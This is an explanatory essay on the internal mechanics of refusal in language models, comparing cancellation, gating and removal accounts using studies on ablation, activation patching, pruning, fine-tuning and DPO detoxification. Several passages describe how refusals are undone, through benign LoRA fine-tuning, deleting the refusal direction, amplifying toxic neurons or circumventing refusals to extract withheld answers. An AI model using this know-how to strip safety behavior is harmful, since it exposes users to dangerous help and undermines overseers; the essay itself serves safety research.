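# Safety behavior in language models as cancellation between opposing parameters

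## How a language model comes to refuse, and how researchers test its parts

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that release such models as chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help robbing a bank. Small changes to the numbers inside a model, including some made for innocent reasons, can bring harmful answers back. One explanation is that safety training leaves the ability to give those answers intact and adds something that counteracts it, so that users see only the difference between the two opposing effects. Judging that explanation requires knowing how training produces a refusal and what the standard experiments on the inside of a model can prove.

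### From predicting text to declining requests

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Their pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and the rest of the base training took about 47 days, compared with 9 days for everything afterwards. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely. Training on text about poisons and fraud improves the model's predictions,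 just as training on text about gardening does.

Safety training comes in the later, shorter phase. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or other models write good answers to sample requests and the network learns to predict those answers. The good answer to a harmful request is typically a refusal. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT. Training sets have grown since then. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 recipe with 2.1 million supervised examples, about 11,000 of which come from one of its safety datasets.

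Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using comparisons between answers instead of example answers to imitate. Raters see several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far the language model's output probabilities move from their starting values, but it doesn't determine which internal parts change.

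Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train straight on pairs of answers, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, by minimizing

loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In safety training, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one the help the user asked for.

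*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these steps on a small Olmo 3 model using SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, and supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate somewhat, and reinforcement learning partly reversed the rise, leaving the finished model at 3.9%. The 39.0% probably understates the base model's capacity for unsafe answers, since a version trained directly from it on general chat alone gave them 55.7% of the time.

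Developers now train for more than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward for an answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A general overview that omits dangerous details can score highly, and so can a refusal that offers alternatives. A model trained this way may respond safely to a request without refusing it, which complicates any measurement that only counts refusals.

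### A running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward component, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Both *add* their output to the residual stream, which then passes to the next layer.

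The MLP's output is itself a sum. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it as

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …,  with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Each term is one neuron. The vector vᵢ is fixed after training. The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation, which depends on how well the current state x matches the neuron's input weights kᵢ (f is a fixed nonlinear function). The input therefore determines how much of vᵢ the neuron adds to the residual stream and, in many models, whether the sign is positive or negative. The GPT-2 model that Geva and colleagues examined has about 36,000 such vectors, and some are easy to interpret. For example, one raises the scores of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Newer models such as Llama and Gemma use a slightly different MLP with an extra gate, but its output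 is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors, as Yang, Sondej and colleagues note in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024).

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the final state with that token's vector u. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. Because the final state is the sum of the components' outputs, the logit is also a sum, to which neuron i contributes mᵢ(u · vᵢ).

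The same arithmetic applies to a refusal. The refusal gap is the average score of tokens that begin a refusal ("Sorry") minus the average score of tokens that begin a compliant answer ("Sure"). Each neuron raises or lowers the gap by a definite amount. A gap of 2 could come from one neuron contributing 2 while the others contribute nothing, or from one contributing 9 and another −7. The first token of the answer would look the same in both cases.

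Most models rescale the final state before scoring it, a step called layer normalization. Geva and colleagues left this step out of their formulas, then checked that the omission did not change their findings. A more important limitation is that the sum counts only what a neuron writes directly. The neuron's output also feeds into later layers, whose activations respond nonlinearly, so a neuron with a tiny direct share can still have a large indirect effect, and researchers need an experiment to find out whether it does.

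### Reading, breaking and copying

A linear probe is the least invasive of the research tools because it doesn't change the model. Researchers collect residual-stream states for two kinds of input and fit a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between them. Yang and colleagues fitted probes to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, and the probes were right more than 91% of the time in all four of their models. But as Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) write in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, decodability "says what the model's states carry, not what the model uses". They could also decode whether a request was long or short, a property they chose because it has nothing to do with harm. They also use frozen probes, which are fitted on one model and applied unchanged to a modified version, to test whether the old boundary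 still works there. A newly fitted probe would show only that some boundary exists.

Researchers have to change a model's parts to learn which ones a behavior needs. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero, or to its average value, and observe what the model can no longer do. For example, they might give a model the words "The Colosseum is in", ablate one MLP layer, and check whether the model still outputs "Rome". If it doesn't, the model needed that layer, but perhaps only to process English rather than to recognize the landmark. Researchers can also ablate a direction by deleting the part of the model's internal state that lies along it. In safety research, this is usually the refusal direction, along which states for refused and answered requests differ on average.

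Activation patching is more exact. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves some activations, and pastes them into the run on the other. If pasting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run makes the model answer "Rome", those activations are enough to produce the answer, given the rest of the model. If pasting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run stops the model from answering "Rome", the model needed the replaced activations to give that answer.

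Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different results. If either of two parts can do a job alone, disabling one breaks nothing, so a test of necessity misses both. A test of sufficiency misses them when the job requires both, because restoring only one has no effect. Models do contain redundant parts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when another is disabled, in one study making up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a set of components "the" mechanism because patching it changes the output, since other pathways might have the same effect.

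Heimersheim and Nanda also note that some attention heads consistently push a model away from the right answer, and that disrupting them improves performance. An analyst who finds half of the helpful parts but misses all of the harmful ones may therefore seem to have explained the whole behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

Researchers can also patch activations from one model into another. Yang and colleagues took models from before DPO and set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO, to measure how much of the training's effect acts through those neurons.

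Pruning ablates individual weights by permanently setting them to zero for every input. Models have too many weights to test one by one, so researchers estimate the effects. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) multiply each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to it, where the loss is low if the model finds a given harmful answer likely. To a first approximation, zeroing the weight changes the loss by minus that product. A negative product therefore marks a weight that supports the harmful answer, and a positive one marks a weight that suppresses it. Many pruning methods keep only the size of the product, which would not distinguish between the two. If pruning a set of weights stops a behavior and leaves the model's other abilities largely intact, that set was necessary for the behavior. Orgad and colleagues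 do not claim that the set is sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

The last tool is further training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. Companies use it to fit a model to the style of their help desk, for example. It freezes the original weights and adds to selected weight matrices a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. If a behavior changes after such training, a low-rank correction to the selected matrices was enough to change it. The experiment doesn't show whether the training uncovered an ability or taught it. The best clue is the content of the training data.

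### Refused, harmful, or neither

All of these experiments end with somebody scoring answers, and the scores can disagree. The cheapest is a refusal rate based on keywords. In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), for instance, an answer counts as a refusal if it contains at least one phrase from a list, while a language model acting as judge separately grades its harmfulness from 1 to 5. A harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests on which the model gives the help asked for. Harmfulness scores add degrees. The StrongREJECT score of Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, is

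score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Here are five invented answers to one harmful request, scored in each way:

| Answer | Refusal phrase? | Judge's label | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines outright | yes | refusal | 0 |
| Lectures on the dangers, never says no | no | deflection | 0 |
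| Agrees, then writes gibberish | no | incoherent | 0 |
| Agrees, gives vague and doubtful help | no | compliance | 0.25 |
| Apologizes, then explains everything | yes | compliance | 1 |

Keyword matching counted 60% of the model's responses as failures to refuse. The model complied 40% of the time, and its average harmfulness was 0.25. Output like that in the gibberish row also occurs in real experiments. Orgad and colleagues report that models often produced incoherent text when they could no longer refuse and the researchers had also pruned the weights supporting harmful answers.

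Souly and colleagues checked such measures against human ratings of 1,361 answers, most of them to prompts reworded to get around refusal. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own rubric was off by 0.01. Filters for toxic language are no substitute, because an abusive answer may contain no help and a dangerous one may be polite, as Mu (2026) observes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Mu compared six evaluators, all more elaborate than these, on the same human-labeled answers. On one of the two datasets, their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 81% to 93%, so the choice of evaluator can still change a result.

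Two judges given the same instructions can disagree. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two language models grade the answers of 21 models, including their own. The judges' figures for needless refusals of harmless prompts correlated almost perfectly (0.990), but their figures for harmful compliance correlated only weakly (0.356). Cao and colleagues found that their two judges agreed on whether the model had complied for 98.7% of answers. These statistics are not directly comparable, and the prompts also differed. Cao and colleagues used openly harmful requests, while much of Al Hasan and Biswas's material was borderline or implicit, where judges would be expected to disagree more. Al Hasan and Biswas also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. One model refused 41%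 of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of toxic ones.

### The puzzle

Cao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a widely used open model from Meta, using a judge that looks for actual compliance. The model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. They then briefly trained copies of it with LoRA on ordinary, harmless data. Some copies kept refusing as before, but the others complied with 34% to 59% of the same requests, including the one about bank robbery.

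Nothing in the fine-tuning data explained how to rob a bank or suggested that doing so was acceptable, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model how to help. More likely, the model already had the ability when it was refusing more than 99 times in 100, and the fine-tuning disrupted whatever had kept that ability out of its answers.

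## What cancellation means, and how it differs from gating and removal

A model could keep a harmful ability out of its answers in three ways. In cancellation, some of its parts push toward giving the help while others push harder toward a refusal. In gating, the parts that would produce the help stay inactive. In removal, training has destroyed the ability, though that wouldn't explain how Cao and colleagues got harmful answers back by training on harmless data. The user sees the same refusal in all three cases, but they fail in different ways.

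### The refusal gap as a sum

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, write the refusal gap as a single dot product. If d is the average vector of the refusal tokens minus that of the compliance tokens, and h is the final state of the residual stream, the gap is, up to a constant,

F = d · h = m₁(d · v₁) + m₂(d · v₂) + … + (the same product for everything else written to the stream)

where mᵢ is again the activation of neuron i and vᵢ its fixed vector. A positive F predicts a refusal, and Liu and colleagues found that the prediction held for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families. The sign of d · vᵢ doesn't settle which way a neuron pushes. Where activations can be negative, a neuron whose vector points toward compliance can still raise F.

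If P is the sum of the positive terms and −N is the sum of the negative ones, then F = P − N. Cancellation means that P and N are both large compared with F, that both are present on the same request, and that their difference determines whether the model refuses.

Every big network would show cancellation if P and N only had to be "large". Qwen3-4B, the small model that Liu and colleagues studied most closely, has 350,208 neurons. If each added or subtracted 0.01 at random, P and N would each be about 1,750, and F would typically be around 6 in either direction. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) removes this background by subtracting each component's contribution on a matched control prompt, while holding the scale of the final normalization fixed so that the contributions still add up. But the subtraction would also hide any push toward compliance that a model applies equally to all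 requests, such as a general habit of helpfulness, which is an obvious candidate for the compliance side. A better test is whether ablating some identifiable set of components makes refusal markedly stronger, while ablating the same number of random components does not.

### Opposition between what?

This definition concerns opposition between parts of the finished model. Researchers also describe opposition between the original weights and the changes that safety training made to them, or between directions in the activations. Evidence for one kind of opposition isn't evidence for the others.

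Suppose a base model has a gap of −6 on harmful requests and safety training raises it to +2. Training could have produced this change of +8 by adding a push toward refusal on top of an unchanged push toward compliance, or by shutting down the compliance pathway, so a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish cancellation from gating. The base model also doesn't always lean toward compliance. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues measured a gap of about +4 before post-training and about +16 after it, which suggests that the original weights and the update push the same way. They attribute this to safety-filtered pretraining data, though the base model may also begin sentences with "I" for reasons unrelated to refusal. The weight changes large enough for them to detect were all in the attention layers, and none were in the 50 neurons they had linked to refusal. Neurons can therefore push toward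 refusal even if training made its changes elsewhere.

Two contributions cancel only to the extent that they point in opposite directions, or at least have opposite effects on F. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the refusal direction of a finished Olmo 3 model with the direction that separates the same requests in its base model. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, where 1 would mean the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Post-training had mostly built a new direction, which doesn't offset the old one because the two are almost perpendicular.

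*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a small artificial network that compresses 16 features into four dimensions, with two of them, A and B, placed in exactly opposite directions. The internal state holds only the difference between A and B. If A has strength 0.3 and B is absent, the state is the same as when A has strength 0.6 and B has 0.3, and no later computation can tell these inputs apart. If pushes toward refusal and compliance canceled along a single direction of the residual stream, a probe at that point would also find only the difference. Researchers would have to examine the components that write to the stream to see the separate pushes.

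### A worked example

Suppose two models both have a refusal gap of +2 on a harmful request. In the first, the refusal side contributes +8 and the compliance side contributes −6. In the second, a gate keeps most of the compliance pathway inactive, so the compliance side contributes only −0.5, and +2.5 on the refusal side is enough to produce the same gap.

| | Cancellation | Gating |
|---|---|---|
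| Push toward refusal | +8 | +2.5 |
| Push toward compliance | −6 | −0.5 |
| Refusal gap F | +2 | +2 |
| F after losing half the refusal push | −2 | +0.75 |
| F after losing the compliance push | +8 | +2.5 |
| F after losing the gate | (no gate) | −3.5 |

The first model stops refusing once it has lost more than a quarter of its refusal push. The second can lose almost four-fifths.

If each total varies independently from request to request, with a standard deviation of 10% of its size, the standard deviation of F is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 in the first model (cancellation) and √(0.25² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.255 in the second (gating). The margin is therefore 2 standard deviations under cancellation and about 7.8 under gating. If the noise is normally distributed, the cancellation model fails on about one request in 44 and the gating model almost never fails.

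This result depends on the kind of noise. If the disturbances had the same absolute size in both models, the margins would be equal. If both sides shrank together, the first model would still refuse (halving each leaves 4 − 3 = +1). Cancellation is dangerous when a disturbance affects only one side and grows in proportion to that side's size.

A gated model isn't necessarily safer, because the 7.8 applies only while the gate works. If the gate fails, the full −6 returns against a refusal push of only 2.5. The result is −3.5, which is further into compliance than the damaged first model's −2. The gate might also be small enough for a minor change to disable, so losing refusals after a minor change isn't by itself evidence of cancellation.

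Under removal, the difference appears after the first token. Refusal can still break down, and the answer may then begin with "Sure", but no usable help follows. F doesn't capture this because it covers only the opening.

### Gates in practice

Frank's experiments come closest to showing a gate, which Frank defines as an upstream component whose state influences whether a later cascade begins. In Qwen3-8B, on politically sensitive prompts, the best candidate was an attention head that supplied less than 1% of the direct push on the output. It ranked 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by direct contribution, so a search for large contributions would have missed it. Yet when Frank disabled the head, the contributions of five of the six later heads tested became smaller.

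Frank's candidate gate helps start the push toward refusal, whereas the gate in the worked example keeps the push toward compliance from starting. A model could have a gate like Frank's and still depend on cancellation further along, with the −6 push toward compliance present the whole time. The candidate gates also aren't the only components that control refusal. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, human raters still counted 32 of 33 answers as refusals after Frank disabled the candidate. With ten heads across several layers disabled, they counted 8 of 33.

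Other researchers use "gating" more loosely. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through its training stages and found that it refused more culturally sensitive questions, while the accuracy of the answers it still gave did not fall. The paper calls this pattern "consistent with gating rather than erasure". The pattern is evidence against removal, but it does not show whether the tendency to answer was still active and opposing the refusal, or was inactive.

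Whether a mechanism looks like cancellation or gating also depends on where it is measured. In one experiment, Samanta and colleagues trained their network to stop reporting feature B without letting its internal representation change. In all 100 networks with opposed features, B still raised the input to its output unit, but training had lowered a constant that the unit adds to that input, and the unit outputs zero whenever the total is negative. Two opposing quantities were therefore active at the unit's input, but nothing was left to offset at its output. Because cancellation early in a network can act as a gate for everything after it, a claim about refusal has to specify where the opposing contributions are added. The natural place is the final state, where F is defined.

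### When is a capability gone?

Resetting that single constant restored much of the network's ability to tell inputs with B from inputs without it. Its score rose from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Samanta and colleagues let the internal representation change during suppression, at the same learning rate as the rest of the network, the vector for B shrank to about a hundredth of its length, and resetting the constant did not restore this ability (0.501). That result is much closer to removal, although more flexible classifiers could still detect traces of B.

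A cruder repair turned negative inputs to the output unit into positive ones. This made the output larger, but for inputs *without* B, and the score fell to 0.159. Similarly, a language model can produce more text on a forbidden subject without having recovered anything.

Researchers use different standards for removal in language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", uses a model trained without the data in question as its standard. Teaching a model to refuse, or making certain answers improbable, doesn't meet that standard. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay the same, even if light fine-tuning could. For explaining refusal, the relevant test is whether usable harmful answers return once refusal is disabled.

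Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities and the ability to program in Perl. None of the methods they tested removed a capability both selectively and durably. Two models refused all 159 geography questions, but when asked to judge candidate answers one at a time with yes or no, they identified the true answer 90.8% of the time when it was among the candidates, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model. Results were similar for RMU, a well-known unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a subject. After the deepest edits, yes-or-no questions still identified every true answer tested. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* classifies RMU as erasing knowledge, so whether knowledge appears erased can depend on how researchers phrase the question.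 When Proud and Fram reduced a model's Perl skills without measurable damage elsewhere, eight training examples restored at least half of what it had lost.

If deliberate removal is this difficult, ordinary safety training is unlikely to achieve it by accident. Cancellation and gating are therefore the main remaining explanations.

### Looking at the model while it refuses

Cancellation and gating differ in whether the push toward compliance is active during a refusal. The most direct test is to ablate the components that promote compliance while the model is refusing. F should jump under cancellation (from +2 to +8 in the example) but hardly move under gating. Ablating part of the refusal side is less informative, because the ablated parts may include a gate.

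Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, ran a test of this form on a model that was answering rather than refusing. Llama-3.1-8B refuses some questions about hazardous science when they are open-ended, but almost never when the same questions are multiple-choice. When the researchers ablated the attention heads that contribute most to the choice of letter, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a token that begins refusals rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

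Some increase was inevitable, since probabilities add up to one, but the refusal token would have reached only about 0.012 if the probability the letter lost had spread proportionally over all other tokens. So the letter-choosing heads seem to hold refusal back. It is less clear whether they outweigh a push toward refusal or prevent one from forming. On multiple-choice questions, the model's state lay about as far along the refusal direction as it did for harmless prompts, which suggests that the push was mostly absent. That looks more like gating, with refusal as the gated behavior. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, the other model tested.

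### The argument that refusal is thin

The most common case for the fragility of refusal needs no claim about cancellation. One version is the hypothesis that Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, put forward: safety training teaches a capable but unsafe model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and a small number of components is enough to carry that choice. Spelled out in full, the thin-suppression argument has five premises:

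1. The capability to give harmful help survives safety training.
2. Refusal depends on different parts of the model from those that supply the capability.
3. Those parts are few.
4. Losing them restores harmful compliance and doesn't merely change the wording of the answer.
5. Realistic changes to a model, such as ordinary fine-tuning, hit them.

If all five hold, refusal is fragile.

Li and Kim assume the first premise, because their hypothesis starts from a model that can already fulfill malicious requests. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, offer some direct evidence for it. They asked chat models for figures the models tend to refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country, and got answers by circumventing the refusals. A linear probe could often predict those answers from the model's internal state as it read an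 innocuous sentence naming the country. Probes fitted on base models sometimes worked on the chat versions too. The information had survived, at least for attributes of this kind, which are very different from working instructions for a weapon. But the sentence contained no request, so a successful probe doesn't show that the answer opposes the refusal when someone does ask.

On the second premise, Reblitz-Richardson found that deleting the refusal direction from Olmo 3 ended its refusals but barely changed its moral judgments. This separates refusal from moral judgment, but the premise concerns the capability to give harmful help. The third premise may hold for some models and not others. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse using three methods and found that how the models computed refusal depended on the training method as well as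 the data.

People most often take the fourth premise for granted. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that ablating a small set of neuron activations cut refusal rates by more than half in six of eight models, but StrongREJECT scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues ablated 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, which changed the form of 80% of responses, but only 3 of 520 responses complied with the harmful request. Most of the others changed from a stock refusal to a warning.

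The fine-tuning results of Cao and colleagues address only part of the fifth premise. They show that realistic training can restore harmful compliance, but not that it does so by changing a few refusal components. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly concludes that earlier fine-tuning experiments are compatible with a suppressible layer of behavior but don't rule out other explanations.

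Cancellation would strengthen the argument. Partial damage to the refusal side would be enough to make refusal fail, because the compliance push is already there and takes over once the refusal push drops below it. Refusal could also fail with no damage to the refusal side. In the worked example, this happens if the compliance push rises by more than a third, from 6 to above 8, and training a model to be more helpful might have that effect. The argument would also no longer need its third premise, since refusal could be fragile without being thin if thousands of neurons on one side narrowly outweighed thousands on the other. A single gate would be thin even with no cancellation. The popular picture of safety training as a "wrapper" around a pretrained model fits either mechanism.

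### A model that refuses by default

Some refusals don't fit neatly into this scheme. Anthropic reports that its model Claude declines by default to speculate when asked a question, and answers only when something inhibits that default. The finding comes from a study of made-up facts, not harmful requests. If a model handled harmful requests in the same way, it would be unclear whether the inhibition was cancellation or gating.

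When a model overcomes its default reluctance and answers a harmless question, the mechanism could be cancellation or gating. Suppose the reluctance contributes +8 to the gap, and a negative gap means the model answers. Under cancellation, the inhibiting part writes −11 into the residual stream and leaves the reluctance in place, for a gap of −3. Under gating, it stops the neurons behind the reluctance from activating, so the gap comes only from a general push of −3 toward answering. An experimenter could distinguish the two by ablating those neurons during an answer. The gap would fall from −3 to −11 under cancellation and stay at −3 under gating.

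On a harmful request in the first case, the inhibiting part is inactive, so nothing opposes the +8 and the model refuses by a wide margin. This model relies on cancellation when it answers and on gating when it refuses, because the pathway to an answer never becomes active during a refusal. An account of refusal must describe what happens on refused requests, so this model counts as gated.

Destroying the inhibiting part would make the model refuse everything, including harmless questions. Losing half of the reluctance would still leave a gap of +4 on harmful requests. The model would give harmful answers only if the inhibiting part also responded to harmful requests. Fine-tuning only on answered questions might cause this while leaving every reluctant neuron intact.

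## Opposing neurons in models trained to be less toxic

The claim that safety training offsets a harmful ability instead of removing it draws heavily on experiments with abusive language, not refusal. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes two pretrained models less toxic, meaning less likely to continue a text with obscenities or insults. The models were GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and Llama-2-7B, an early open model from Meta. Neither was a chat assistant, and the prompts were unfinished sentences, not requests. After "Holy", for example, GPT-2's most likely next word was a swear word before DPO and "cow" afterward.

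### Finding the toxic vectors

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labeled as toxic or harmless. The probe learned a direction w in the last layer's residual stream that separated the two kinds with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 MLP neurons whose fixed vectors point most nearly the same way as w. Many of these vectors raise the scores of obscenities. Others are milder, such as one that promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

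To check that such vectors matter for the output, they subtracted one of them from GPT-2's last-layer state while it wrote. On 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from an automated tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic.)

For the DPO training, they built 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and they made the rejected one by steering the model toward toxicity with the probe they had used to find the toxic vectors. Training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 in GPT-2, and from 0.359 to 0.138 in Llama-2.

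### Bypassed in one model, switched off in the other

Training hardly changed the weights, but it did change how strongly the neurons activated. Every set of parameters that Lee and colleagues compared, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. In GPT-2, the toxic neurons' average activations dropped because the residual stream reaching them had shifted.

Suppose a toxic neuron's input weights k give k · x = 3 on some prompt, so the neuron activates at about 3 and writes about three times its vector into the stream. If DPO adds a shift δ to the stream with k · δ = −4, the neuron's input falls to −1. GPT-2's activation function turns −1 into about −0.16, so the neuron writes almost nothing. Lee and colleagues call this shift an "offset" that lets the model bypass the states that trigger toxic neurons.

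They traced the offset to tiny changes in the vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed away from the shift but still contributed to it, because most of the neurons were nearly inactive. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of the vector it adds. For example, a change of −0.5 along the shift, times an activation of −0.1, contributes +0.05. Thousands of these contributions add up even though each weight barely changes, and the small size of the changes also keeps the model's other abilities intact.

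Lee and colleagues did not find this pattern in Llama-2. In its gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one of which can block the other. Both factors shrank in the toxic neurons the researchers examined.

In the terms used here, both results are gating rather than cancellation at the final state, and Llama-2 is the clearer case. In GPT-2, the offset opposes something at the toxic neuron's *input*, which quiets the neuron, so there is little toxic output left to oppose. A sum further upstream produces this gating, as in the small networks of Samanta and colleagues.

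The offset account has since acquired a simpler form. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the effect of DPO on a model's internal state as

h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + α d

where h₀ is the state before training, d is one roughly fixed direction and α is its strength. It also points out that the mathematics of DPO doesn't guarantee a common direction when the competing tokens vary from example to example.

If DPO reduced toxicity entirely through one fixed direction, deleting that direction should restore the toxicity. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this test in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, deleting at each layer the direction of the average difference between the original and the trained model. This restored about 31% of the toxicity that DPO had removed in GPT-2 medium, but less than 2% in Gemma-2B, a small Google model.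 The test is imperfect, because deleting a direction also discards whatever the original model had along it. Still, most of DPO's effect on these models doesn't seem to come from a single direction per layer.

### Switching toxicity back on

Lee and colleagues made a handful of the trained models' toxic neurons respond more strongly, which confirmed that the toxic vectors still worked. GPT-2's toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of fluency. In Llama-2, two variants of this change restored only 36% and 48% of the toxicity that DPO had removed.

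This is good evidence that DPO does not remove those neurons, but weaker evidence that it works by quieting them. Amplifying the same neurons might also have made the original models more toxic, and Lee and colleagues do not report testing this.

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) leaves a similar gap. Of the 196,608 MLP neurons in mGPT, a multilingual model, it identifies 36 that both promoted toxic words and were active on toxic prompts. Their average activations fell after DPO. Manually reducing the activations of the same 36 neurons in the original model cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032. But a manual reduction can be much larger than the one DPO makes, so this result doesn't show how much of DPO's effect comes from these neurons.

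### Following every neuron

Yang and colleagues instead patched in the neurons' average activations after DPO. They tested four models, GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and used Lee and colleagues' pairs for the DPO training. The 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model.

The figure depends on the method. Two earlier versions of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, used projections onto a probe and put the toxic neurons' share at 31.8% and 4.9%, respectively. All of these estimates leave most of the effect unexplained.

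To look for the rest, Yang and colleagues gave every MLP neuron a score for how much its toxic output had changed:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ − mᵢ′vᵢ′) · w / |w|

Here mᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's average activation and its vector before DPO, mᵢ′ and vᵢ′ are the same quantities afterwards, and w is the toxicity probe. A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron writes less in the toxic direction after DPO. The vectors before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so Δᵢ comes mainly from changes in activations, most of which were small.

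A neuron can lower its toxic projection in four ways, because its vector can point toward toxicity or away from it, and its activation before DPO can be positive or negative. Here are four invented neurons, one from each group, that each lower the projection by 0.2:

| Vector | Activation before DPO | v · w / \|w\| | Activation | Toxic projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | positive | +2 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
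| Toxic | negative | +2 | −0.05 → −0.15 | −0.1 → −0.3 |
| Anti-toxic | positive | −2 | 0.50 → 0.60 | −1.0 → −1.2 |
| Anti-toxic | negative | −2 | −0.15 → −0.05 | 0.3 → 0.1 |

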